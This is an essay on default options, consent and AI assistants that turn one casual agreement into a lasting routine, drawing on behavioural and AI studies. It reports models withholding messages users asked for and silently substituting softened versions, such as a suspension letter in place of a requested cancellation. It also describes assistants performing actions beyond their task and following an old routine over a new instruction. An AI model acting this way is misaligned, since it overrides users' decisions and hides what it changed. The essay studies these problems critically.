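A person's own past choices can act as a default, even when nobody has preselected an option. People often go back to the same seat in a room with no seating plan. Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020), in *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, looked for this habit in gambling. Their 37 participants repeatedly chose between a good chance of a small prize and a poor chance of a bigger one. The researchers set the prizes so that one group would mostly prefer the safe gamble and the other the risky one. After 72 choices to establish the pattern, participants made 324 more, and both groups drifted towards the type they were already choosing more often. The same happened in a second experiment, where 36 people chose between possible losses.

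The reason they drifted is uncertain. Couto and colleagues suggest, based on the pattern of response times, that a separate mental process had begun to favour the usual choice, without the person weighing the gambles differently. The evidence is modest, and a session of nearly 400 similar gambles is very different from months of ordinary life. Still, it suggests that repetition can account for part of a settled preference.

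Accepting a default appears to affect later choices less than actively choosing does. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues (2020) had 1,589 people book a hotel and a rental car for an imaginary trip to Toronto. The four-star hotel cost only $5 more than the three-star one, so more than nine in ten took it whether or not it was preselected. The researchers examined how preselecting the hotel affected the next choice, between a standard car and a luxury car.

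| What came before the choice of car | Share choosing the luxury car |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A choice of hotel with nothing preselected | 45.1% |
| A choice of hotel with the four-star one ticked and marked "Recommended for you!" | 33.3% |

Donkers and colleagues explain the difference by what people learn about themselves. Someone who actively picks the better hotel may conclude that they like a bit of luxury and choose the car to match, while someone who leaves a pre-ticked option in place learns much less. An experiment with sofas gave a similar result. Of the people who had actively picked the more expensive frame, 85% then picked the more expensive fabric, compared with 79% of those who had accepted the same frame as a default. People who had rejected that default were the most likely to choose the cheaper fabric.

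So an accepted default can last a long time without becoming a preference that guides other decisions. The user's "sure" to the Friday routine falls somewhere between the two hotel conditions, because the user typed an answer, but to a suggestion the assistant had already made. If that answer is more like leaving the tick in place, it would be rash to conclude that the user likes having meetings declined.

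A default can also change what a choice means. Krijnen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans read about a country where people had to opt in to organ donation, or one where they were donors unless they opted out. Those who read about the opt-in country rated donating as comparable to leaving one's wealth to charity, while those who read about the opt-out country rated it closer to letting someone go ahead in a queue. Participants saw donating as a greater commitment when donors had to opt in. Likewise, a user who turns on data sharing has expressed more than one who leaves it on.

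### Telling people about the default

If defaults worked only because people didn't notice them, pointing them out should remove the effect. *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with hypothetical advance directives, which state the medical care a person would want if they became too ill to decide. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. They answered questions about five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. The preselected answers favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others.

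The researchers told some participants about this before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. They also explained that another group had received the opposite defaults. Everyone then filled in the form again with nothing preselected.

| Participants' situation | Chose comfort when comfort was preselected | Chose comfort when prolonging life was preselected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
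| Not warned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Warned first | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Told afterwards, then choosing again with nothing preselected | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

People who knew that others had received the opposite form had no reason to take their own as advice. The 10-point gap in the warned group therefore probably comes from something else, such as a reference point or the effort of changing the answers. The 7 points that disappeared may have come from implied endorsement, although the warning could also have put people on their guard. The remaining effect was not robust, since it was statistically clear for the average of the five treatments but for only one individual treatment, dialysis.

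The last row is the best evidence here that a default can turn into a person's own choice. On the second form there was no default left to follow, and people knew that the first one had been arbitrary. Many stood by their earlier answers anyway, whether because they had come to believe in them, wanted to be consistent or didn't care to think it through again. When the form asked about their overall goal, by contrast, more than three quarters chose comfort whatever was preselected. The default had no hold on a view that firm. (In an earlier study of seriously ill patients completing real directives, defaults did shift the overall goal, so the firmness may have been peculiar to these highly educated volunteers.)

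Steffel and colleagues went further and told people how the default was meant to influence them. This disclosure made little difference. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate on a university campus. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, 90% of people took whipped cream when it was included and 2% when they had to ask for it. Without the sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. In another experiment, 363 students decided what an imaginary social network could share about them. They shared more when sharing was the default, and a warning did not reduce the difference.

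The researchers also made the setter's motives look bad. Participants who imagined a landlord saying he wanted them to take energy-saving upgrades so that he could get a tax break chose fewer upgrades than those whose landlord said he wanted to help the environment. But both groups chose far more when the upgrades were already included than when they had to add them, about 11 against 5 or 6 on average across the experiment. This seems to conflict with the keyboard study, where suspicion removed the default effect. Suspicion may make people discount the advice but leave the reference point in place, and the keyboard shoppers may have been relying mostly on the advice.

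People rated the landlord as more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, if he explained the effect of the default before they chose. A company could therefore gain customers' trust by disclosing a default that still influences them just as much.

Having people say what they preferred did help. Before choosing, some participants wrote a brief note on why they might want the standard or the upgraded version of each amenity. The default then made a difference of 2.4 upgrades, compared with 4.4 among people who had only read the disclosure. Requiring at least a minute of thought had no such effect. Participants in the apartment study were already spending several minutes on the task, so the required minute added little, and they still lacked a prompt to consider both options together. This result is consistent with the charity experiments, where defaults lost their force once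 people had more than a couple of seconds.

### An assistant that advises, remembers and explains

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. A direct test would have a chatbot or voice assistant preselect an option for some people but not others, and would vary what participants believed about who chose the default and why. No such test seems to exist, so any conclusion about assistants is inferred from experiments involving forms, shops and landlords.

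The inference is easiest for implied endorsement, where people read a default as a recommendation. Every employee gets the same pension form, but an assistant with access to someone's calendar and past conversations could select an option for that person. Suppose a user thinks the assistant would preselect an option in 95% of the cases where it suited them and 5% of the cases where it didn't. If they first thought the option had a 50% chance of suiting them, seeing it preselected would raise that to 95%, compared with 80% for the employee with the pension form. If the user is right about the assistant, following its defaults is a good policy.

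But an assistant also comes with defaults that its company chose for everyone, such as training models on users' conversations. Someone who has found the assistant's suggestions about meetings reliable may extend the same trust to these settings. Krijnen and colleagues expect trust to spread in this way, suggesting that customers who are pleased with an insurer's tailored defaults may accept its future defaults more readily. However, good suggestions about meetings are not evidence of what the company intends to do with users' conversations.

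Users could also trust a default too little. Those who suspect the company of serving itself may discount a default that was chosen for their benefit, as the keyboard shoppers discounted the seller's. Many people doubt that companies will use AI responsibly, so an assistant's defaults won't necessarily have more influence than those on a form.

An assistant can also explain its defaults in as much detail as the user wants. *Beyond Standard Defaults* (Ge and Jiang, 2026) provides the closest evidence on this. It studied "reason defaults", which explain why an option is preselected and who might do better with another. In three studies of hypothetical online shopping, people chose environmentally friendly products more often with a reason default than with an ordinary one. The explanation made the default seem less manipulative and left people feeling less pressured. The advantage was smaller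 for unusual green products than for typical ones.

Ge and Jiang also summarise five earlier experiments with 4,210 participants, in which reason defaults, as good advice should, guided most people to the preselected option while helping those with different interests see that they should opt out. For the Friday routine, the assistant might explain that it suggested declining meetings because the user had moved most of them anyway, but that the routine is a bad idea for anyone whose manager likes to call on Fridays.

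An assistant can easily leave out the second half of that explanation. If it gives only reasons in favour, it repeats the thoughts that a default already brings to mind first, and a fluent explanation may make them more persuasive without making the default any better for the user. The apartment experiments suggest it would be safer to ask the user why they might want Friday afternoons free, and why they might not, before suggesting anything. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works in a conversation, where people may just want to get on with things.

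### Trust, inattention and consent

Suppose two users have both had the Friday routine for eight months. One noticed it in the spring and let it continue because the assistant had been right about her calendar so far. The other has not thought about it since he typed "sure". The first user has her own reason for keeping the routine, even though it rests on the assistant's judgement, just as patients agree to operations because they trust the surgeon who recommends them. The second user has no reason for keeping it. His inattention explains why the routine is still running, but it isn't a reason for him to want it.

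How sound a user's trust is depends on the beliefs behind it. If the first user thinks the assistant picked the routine to suit her, when the company offers it to everyone because users with routines are less likely to cancel, she has misunderstood something that might have changed her answer. Her decision is still her own, but the company can hardly appeal to that decision if it encouraged her mistake.

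A user who keeps the routine because he would hate to lose his free afternoons is harder to classify. He has thought about it, but with a different default he might have had an equally good reason to keep his Fridays open for meetings. His reason can support continuing the routine, though it is weak evidence that he would have chosen it if there had been no default.

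## How an assistant turns one answer into a standing routine

Each of these users began by typing "sure" when the assistant offered a routine. The assistant treated that reply as agreement, stored it in some form, applied it to requests nobody had in mind at the time, and carried on while the user's job and software changed. The result was eight months of declined meetings. The user sees the offer and the reply, but usually very little of what the assistant does afterward.

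Products that could run such a routine already exist. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, personal agents that can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working when its user isn't chatting with it. A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, so the Friday user would need to know whether turning down their manager counts as sensitive.

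### The offer and the answer

The assistant makes its offer in a single sentence, such as "Shall I decline meeting requests on Friday afternoons?" By then the company or its model has already determined what to offer and when. The assistant could have offered to mark the time as busy, to draft refusals for approval, or to try the routine for a month. It could also have waited for a calmer moment than the end of a week with eleven meetings. The user chooses only between this rule and no rule, and may never think of the alternatives.

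Some users would rather not receive unrequested offers at all. Kochar and colleagues list controls that they think people should have over AI agents, including one that stops an agent from opening conversations with suggestions, reminders or check-ins. In their October 2026 audit, only 8 of the 24 products to which the question applied documented a way to turn off proactive suggestions and background AI.

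Companies have their own reasons to make offers. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples of AI features and related changes in 53 existing apps. In the note-taking app Notion, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Adobe Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, then suggested the same feature again after users closed it. The researchers suspect that such designs lead some people to click out of curiosity or by mistake. They gathered the examples from their own devices, acquaintances and social media, so the collection can't show how common the practice is, but it does suggest caution in interpreting a user's yes to a well-placed offer.

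A user could just as naturally say "Sure" to "Shall I decline this one?" The two questions lead to very different results, but the user responds to both in the same way. A form for creating a calendar rule might have boxes for a start date, an end date and exceptions, and the user would have to think about each one. The assistant makes these choices itself, which spares the user that effort.

### What the assistant stores

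To act on the answer next Friday, the assistant needs a record of it. It might create a scheduled task, a standing permission (a stored rule that lets it take a kind of action in future without a new request), or a line in its memory. The user may see nothing at this point, although the wording can matter a great deal. If the exchange began with the user complaining about a deadline in March, the assistant could plausibly record what the user agreed to as "Decline Friday afternoon requests until the deadline" or as "Prefers no meetings on Friday afternoons", which has no end date.

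The closest evidence on how assistants make such records comes from ChatGPT's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their chat histories, and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that ChatGPT had made more than 95% of the entries without an explicit instruction among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". Users can review, change or delete what it has saved.

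These percentages probably overstate how often ChatGPT stored things unprompted. Both teams counted a memory as requested only if the user's message contained a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "save", though Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and other languages. If ChatGPT offered to remember something and the user typed "sure", the memory would have counted as unrequested. The studies show that people rarely tell ChatGPT to remember something, but they don't show how often people would object to it doing so.

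Dash and colleagues classed 84% of the memory entries as directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. But a grounded entry can still overstate what the user said. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

Both studies examined an earlier version of the memory. OpenAI has since described a newer version, which uses a background process called "dreaming" to learn from many conversations at once. If that process produced a Friday rule, a user who asked why the rule exists might find no specific point at which they said "sure" to it.

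### When people write the rules themselves

If a casual yes is a poor basis for a standing rule, it might help to have people set their rules deliberately before the agent starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents with no professional background in software.

Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals. The other seven went beyond the task ("overreach"), such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.

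The third group began by writing four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Questions per person during the day | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the assistant asked |
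|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model reviews first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Write standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every time (uncertainty interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewing first (3.2 to 25.8). They felt no less in control than the others.

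Bad rules were only a small part of the problem. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so the assistant asked participants about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, users had approved 133 themselves, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

Some participants approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle certain actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had answered "never" to an overreach action, but the assistant later asked about it because the rule for that category was "ask". The rule-writers approved the action in 24 of those cases.

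The study didn't collect participants' reasons, so it can't explain why rule-writers said yes more often. They may have felt that their rules already covered the dangerous cases. Part of the gap in approval rates could also come from who was asked. Ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private information, so the assistant asked only the more willing participants about it. This doesn't affect the main result, which counts everything the "never" rules blocked.

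Recruitment was also uneven. The researcher first assigned participants to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone, which increased its usable sample from 16 to 35. Without the extra recruits, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the added recruitment doesn't seem to have created the effect. The difference from deciding every time remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the difference from model review did not, so that result is less secure.

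No one's real money or messages were at stake, and people don't always mind overreach. When the assistant asked rule-writers whether it could call the airport to confirm the flight, all 31 agreed. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the result applies only to rules written this way, with four broad categories, and more specific rules might do better.

For sending or publishing information, 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". The Friday user's assistant sends refusals to other people without asking, which is equivalent to "allow". Declining Friday meetings is a much narrower permission than sending information in general, and many people may be happy to grant it. Even so, a quick exchange can give an assistant a kind of permission that people seldom choose when they see the alternatives side by side.

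### New requests and new instructions

Once the rule exists, the assistant has to decide whether it applies when a colleague suggests a quick coffee at two or sends an invitation that runs from 11:30 to 12:30. The user sees at most the result, and may not be able to tell which rule produced it.

Language models are not entirely consistent at this kind of sorting. In a separate test in the permissions study, a model labelled software tools by their consequences so that a rule such as "never delete" could apply to them. In a simulation, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different runs, whereas ten clear ones always got the same labels. If calendar rules work similarly, an assistant might decline a borderline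 invitation one week and leave a nearly identical one in the calendar the next.

The case is harder when the user's new instruction conflicts with the old one. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studies assistants that let a picture of the user built up over earlier exchanges override the user's current request without permission. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in".

In one experiment, six models each discussed a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who had removed an employee called Alex four months earlier. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back. Five of the models also received the same requests without the conversation, and they wrote the message in all 130 trials. After the conversation, the six models withheld it in 73 of 270 trials. GPT-5.5 always wrote it, while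 Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 trials.

A refusal is easier to notice than an unrequested change. Of the 197 messages the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, most of which softened the tone but kept the decision. In another scenario, a founder talked through a planned stock market listing, decided to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. The model carried out that decision cleanly in 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45 and wrote one announcing a pause or delay in the other 36.

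Yang then tested what people do with such a substitute. The 360 participants played an investor who had used an assistant to write a letter supporting a startup, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted. When it wrote the cancellation, 53 of 60 people sent it. When it wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, without saying so, 45 of 60 sent that, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants found this assistant hardly more inclined to question their decision than the one that wrote the cancellation.

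The 75% shouldn't be read as the share of people who were fooled. Many participants were wavering, and even among those whose assistant had complied, 43% ended up saying they would rather suspend. Yang asked about their final intention only after they had acted, so those who sent the substitute may have noticed the change and accepted it. Participants could request changes to the letter but couldn't edit it themselves. The experiments also used a history from one long interaction, so it is still untested whether memories stored over several months have the same effect.

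Suppose in the sixth month the Friday user types "accept the review with finance this Friday". An assistant that replies "You usually keep Fridays free. Are you sure?" may be irritating, but it leaves the decision with the user. If the assistant asks finance to move the review to Monday, it has followed the routine instead of the instruction, and the user may not find out until Friday.

People sometimes want an earlier instruction to override a later one. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn how to do it. When they later asked for a complete section, the assistant held them to the earlier rule, and they were delighted. Unlike the Friday user, who only said "sure," the programmer had asked for a rule that would bind them later.

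### Running out of sight

On most Fridays the user sees an empty afternoon, which looks the same whether nobody asked for a meeting or the assistant declined five. A routine that works well therefore gives the user few reasons to think about it, which adds to the inattention that already keeps defaults in place.

Kochar and colleagues distinguish three things a user might want to stop an agent from doing after it finishes a task: staying present, starting new activity unasked, and expanding its scope.

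| What the user rules out | What this would mean for Friday meetings | Related control in the audit | Products documenting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining present | The assistant declines one meeting as requested, then loses its access to the calendar | Revoking an agent's access | 11 of 28 |
| Starting activity unasked | The assistant keeps its access but declines a meeting only when told to | Pausing or deleting scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
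| Expanding scope | The assistant declines Friday meetings by itself but doesn't move on to the user's email or travel | Limiting the apps, sites and files an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |

Unasked activity requires presence, and expansion requires unasked activity, so a user who rules out presence rules out all three. Any routine requires the agent to stay and to act without a new request, so a user who wants the Friday routine has to accept presence and unasked activity. They don't have to accept expansion, but it never came up in the original exchange.

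The counts come from the audit of 30 products described earlier. The researchers used a language model to collect the companies' policies and help pages, then checked each page by hand. They worked from the United States and may have missed controls that appear after logging in, so some of the 11 products with no documented way to pause a scheduled task may still have a pause button. But a user who suspects that an old routine is still running would have to search for it.

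An agent carrying out a task also encounters defaults that other companies have set. Suppose a calendar's form for declining an invitation has "all meetings in this series" selected by default. The user never sees the form, so unless the agent changes that option, their colleagues will receive a refusal for every week of the year instead of just one.

Agents often keep preselected options. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models, in a simulated online grocery shop. Each agent had to buy six products and had two options for each. The preselected option varied, so an agent unaffected by defaults would keep it half the time. Agents with reasoning switched off kept it about 92% of the time. Those with reasoning set to high kept it about 86% of the time, which means preselection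 still changed about 36 choices in every 100. The agents responded more strongly to defaults than the human shoppers in the experiment on which the study was based.

The models behind this average differed widely. With high reasoning, agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it 100% of the time. More reasoning didn't always protect agents from influence. When the shop labelled one option as having the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

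The agents' models were older than GPT-6 Astra, which powers Dots, and newer ones may behave differently. The agents also had no instructions about which products their user liked, so keeping the preselected one didn't go against anybody's wishes. An agent with a clear instruction might well override a default. But the Friday user gave no instruction about repeated meetings either. If the agent leaves the series option selected, it has accepted the calendar company's default, the user has accepted the assistant's, and nobody has considered whether the user wants to leave the weekly meeting for good.

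### When the tools or the job change

Software updates may change what a routine can do. Kochar and colleagues treat agreeing to add an AI feature and agreeing to run it as separate decisions, and they don't count an update that switches the feature on as consent to either. Beignon and colleagues list "imposing AI use by default" among the strategies they found. For example, the WhatsApp search bar that people had used to find contacts and conversations began leading to Meta's assistant as well, so someone who keeps typing there can end up using an AI feature without having decided to. In the audit, 18 of the 22 products to which the question applied documented a way to turn off an AI feature, but users first have to notice that the feature is there.

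Kochar and colleagues built a prototype that records the categories of tool a user has agreed to and checks every use of a tool against that record. In one example, a user signs up for a productivity assistant and agrees to let it read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds two tools without asking, one that sends email and one that tracks the user's behaviour in the background. Neither category is on the record, so both tools stay off until the user approves them. Without the check, both would be available as soon as the update arrived, as if the original agreement had covered them.

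The prototype shows that such a check is technically possible, though the researchers didn't test it on users. How well the check works also depends on how broad the categories are. If a user had agreed to "calendar access", a new tool that shares their free time with outside companies might be allowed under that category. A narrower category would catch it, but the assistant would have to ask the user more often.

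Another of their prototypes, the travel-booking agent, shows how much can depend on whether a platform's own defaults count as permission. Booking the trip involves four actions, including buying a nonrefundable ticket and sending passport details to the airline. The platform adds two more, tracking fares and signing the user up for a newsletter. If the platform's defaults count as the user's consent, four of the six actions run without approval. Otherwise, the agent asks first and doesn't act if the user is unavailable. For the Friday routine, not acting would mean leaving an invitation unanswered, which is safer than refusing it but could still annoy the sender.

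None of these checks would detect the change of manager. Her arrival didn't involve a software update, and the assistant is using the same tool on the same calendar for the same kind of action as before. Only the consequences are different, because the assistant is now declining invitations from someone the user can't easily ignore. To recognise that, it would need a record of why the user agreed, perhaps that Friday meetings were mostly optional at the time. If it stored only "Prefers no meetings on Friday afternoons", it has nothing to compare the new situation with.

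## When it is fair to steer people by default

The Friday user agreed to a rule that a company or its model had devised. Since many people keep whatever settings they start with, whoever devises these rules has considerable influence over other people's working weeks. Economists and philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about when it is acceptable to use that influence deliberately. They mostly had pensions, cafeterias and organ donation in mind, and parts of the argument change when the default belongs to an assistant that can hold a conversation.

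### Libertarian paternalism

The best-known defence of steering people by default is libertarian paternalism, which the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein named in 2003. It is paternalist because the person arranging the choice tries to make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves", and libertarian because everyone stays free to pick something else.

Thaler and Sunstein's standard example, in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), is the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange the food at random, or to make customers as fat as possible, or to match what she thinks they would have picked anyway, or to make them best off. Some dish has to come first, so she will influence customers whatever she does, and Thaler and Sunstein see little reason why she shouldn't do it for the customers'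 good.

The defence of steering people by default has three premises: some default is unavoidable, people can easily change it, and whoever sets it is aiming for something those people would themselves call an improvement. A workplace pension meets all three fairly well. An employer that enrols nobody has still set a default contribution of zero, employees can change it with a form, and some of those who don't save would like to, as did a third of one group of non-savers in the Afghan experiment. An AI assistant's defaults don't always meet the three premises as well.

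### An assistant could simply ask

A cafeteria director can't interview everyone in the queue, but an assistant is already talking to its user. Before setting anything up, it could ask, "Just this Friday, or every Friday until you tell me to stop?" Answering takes perhaps five seconds. If the user closes the window instead, the assistant can leave the invitation in the calendar, where it would have been anyway.

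Sunstein responds to this kind of argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He points out that people often prefer not to choose, and that forcing them to decide when they would rather leave it to others is itself paternalistic. An assistant that asked about every detail of the Friday rule would be extremely annoying to use.

An assistant has to decide most things without asking the user, but it could ask about almost any one of them. A company defending one of its defaults therefore has to explain why asking wasn't worth five seconds of the user's time, and saying that it had to pick something isn't enough. That is easy to explain for the wording of a refusal, and much harder for whether the rule ever ends or whether the company may train its models on the user's conversations.

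Even when there has to be a default, some reasons for choosing a particular one are unacceptable. The cafeteria director has to put some dish first, but she shouldn't take money from the cake supplier to put cake first.

### How easy it is to leave

Opting out of an assistant's default can be easier than opting out of a pension with any form, because the user only has to type "stop declining my Friday meetings". But an easy opt-out protects only people who think of using it. In the search-engine study, switching back took a minute, and the researchers still estimated that about a third of users never thought about it.

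Opting out of one default can also be much easier than opting out of all of them. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a user who, like Dormann, reports that iOS 27 has no single switch for Apple's AI features. Turning off each feature may take only seconds, but someone who wants none of them has to find every switch.

Opting out later doesn't undo what has already happened. An employee who discovers after six months that she has been saving by default still has the money, but a user who discovers the Friday routine after eight months can't attend the meetings the assistant declined. Data sharing can also have lasting effects. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* says the company may keep data collected from people who opt in. It may keep most of this data for up to two years and a small reviewed portion for longer. When a default has irreversible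 effects, the freedom to opt out later is worth less, and the case for asking first is stronger.

### Control over one's own judgement

In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to influence that works through flaws in people's decision-making, even when it leaves every option open. The resulting choice reflects the tactics of whoever arranged it, and not only the chooser's own evaluation of the options. They contrast this with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh. They suggest that shaping someone's choices can be more insidious than openly restricting them, since a person can see a ban and argue with it.

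How strongly Hausman and Welch's objection applies to a default depends on why people keep it. The objection is strongest when a default persists through inertia, because people who have forgotten a setting are no longer evaluating the options. It is weak against honest advice, which people still weigh when they accept it.

A defender of defaults can rightly reply that there was no independent judgement to protect, since without the routine, inertia might have kept the same user in dull Friday meetings. But a user happening to get stuck is different from a company relying on it. A company that relies on users forgetting to change a default has a reason not to remind them, while one that chose the same default as its best guess about what people want does not, and may even be glad to learn that it guessed wrong.

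Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviews 61 studies of defaults alongside the ethical literature, and describes another way defaults can reduce autonomy. Choices help shape how people see themselves, and observers regard donors as less intrinsically motivated if the donation was the default. If an assistant keeps a user's Friday afternoons free by default, the user gets the time but may not come to see themselves as someone who protects it. That probably doesn't matter for a calendar, but it matters more if an assistant settles most of a person's small choices for years.

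### Whether a watchful person could notice

The philosopher Luc Bovens proposed a condition that is easier to check. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), he observes that nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them. In his view, a watchful person should be able to identify each nudge as it happens, and a general announcement that an institution uses nudges is not enough. Fruit at eye level meets this condition because anyone who looks around can see how the food is arranged. A subliminal message in a film fails it, even if the cinema has posted a notice that it uses such messages.

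Bovens asks only that people be able to notice a default, which protects their chance to object. People often keep following a default after being told about it, so a default can meet his condition and lose little of its effect.

A pre-ticked box passes because the user can see it. The Friday routine passes on the day the assistant offers it, since the user can read the offer on the screen. It may not pass later, when the assistant declines a meeting and leaves an empty slot. A calendar entry such as "Declined: budget review, 2 pm" would show the user what the assistant did without asking them anything.

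Defaults tailored to one person are harder to justify. Someone given a pension form can compare it with a colleague's, but someone using an assistant can't see what it suggested to other people, or whether it offered them an option that it left out for this user. The user may therefore notice a suggestion without being able to tell that it is steering them.

### When approval comes after the default

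The phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't specify when people should judge. Suppose a company turns on the Friday routine for one group of users and leaves it off for another. When asked six months later, 80% of each group say they are happy with what they have. The company could cite the first group's answers to support the routine and the second group's to support having no routine. This illustrates the circularity objection, which holds that people's later approval of a default can't justify it if the default shaped their preferences.

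Lemken supports the objection with experiments in which a default's effect lasted after the researchers had restored the original conditions. Many writers hold that a default is legitimate only if a majority endorses it. Lemken points out that, by that standard, a default can in theory become more legitimate simply because people have lived with it for a long time.

In *"Better off, as judged by themselves"* (2018), Sunstein distinguishes people who already had a clear preference, which the nudge helps them satisfy, from people who want help with self-control. In both cases, people's own judgement gives whoever sets the default a usable standard. But he concedes that this standard doesn't identify a single right answer when the nudge creates the preference or when people would be content with either outcome.

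An experiment can show how many people want the routine only because they are used to it. Suppose the company starts one group with the routine and another without it, then makes everyone choose with nothing preselected. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second want the routine, and the default never puts anyone off, then about 20% of users want it either way, 20% reject it either way, and 60% prefer whatever they are used to. The approval of that 60% is no evidence for the routine. If the figures were 80% and 75%, only 5% would prefer whatever they are used to, and the company could fairly say that most people want the routine.

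A preference that a user held before a default began can't be a product of that default. An assistant could ask new users how they would like to spend their Fridays, save the answer, and later compare it with their actual routine. People change their minds for good reasons, so the early answer shouldn't always take priority. But if a user once wanted to keep Fridays open for colleagues and now can't imagine giving up the free time, the change is worth pointing out to them.

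### Four ways to settle a setting

When setting a default, a company can give everyone the option it prefers, give everyone the option most people would pick if they were informed, tailor the default to each person, or make everyone choose. In a 2003 article, Thaler and Sunstein suggest some rules of thumb for someone who doesn't know what is best: go by what most people would choose if they had to, require an explicit choice, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. The last rule is risky for an assistant because few people may opt out even if many would rather have the setting off, as Mozilla's 1% showed.

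*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by Gabriel Carroll, James Choi and colleagues, is the main study of when active choice works better than a default. Until late 1997, a large American company gave new employees thirty days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. It then moved to enrolment by telephone, and employees who didn't call stayed out. Three months into the job, 69% of those who had to return the form had joined, compared with 41% of those hired a year later under the telephone system. The later group took about thirty months to reach the savings pattern that the earlier group had at three months. The company didn't assign employees to the two systems at random, but ordinary differences between two years' recruits are unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

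Carroll and colleagues also worked out which system an employer should choose if it wants what is best for its employees. A default near the average suits people with average needs. Others may keep it even though it is bad for them, because it isn't bad enough to make them act today. By the earlier formula for postponement, people who face $5 of effort and give everything after today a weight of 0.8 put off a change that gains them less than $1.25 a day. Someone who loses $1 a day to a mediocre default may therefore stay for months, whereas someone who loses $2 a day to a terrible one leaves at once. If needs vary widely and people are prone to procrastinate, the employer should make everyone choose. If employees don't understand pensions well enough to choose, a default becomes more attractive.

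A rougher calculation for an assistant gives similar conditions. Let m be the share of users whom a default doesn't suit, s the fraction of the year such a user spends with it on average, and w the cost of a whole year with the wrong setting. The default then costs m × s × w per user. Asking costs each user a small amount of bother, q. It also costs e × w, where e is the share of users who give an answer that doesn't suit them and keep it all year. Asking is therefore better if

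q < (m × s − e) × w

In the table, a year with the wrong setting costs $24 and a question costs 50 cents. The value of s is 0.6, which is close to the average over a year under the earlier inattention figures. The other numbers are made up for illustration.

| Policy | Users split 60 to 40, and 5% answer wrongly | Users split 98 to 2, and 5% answer wrongly | Users split 60 to 40, and 35% answer wrongly |
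|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the option the minority wants, because it suits the company | $8.64 | $14.11 | $8.64 |
| Everyone gets the option most would pick if informed | $5.76 | $0.29 | $5.76 |
| Personalised default, wrong for 10% (2% where users nearly agree) | $1.44 | $0.29 | $1.44 |
| Active choice | $1.70 | $1.70 | $8.90 |

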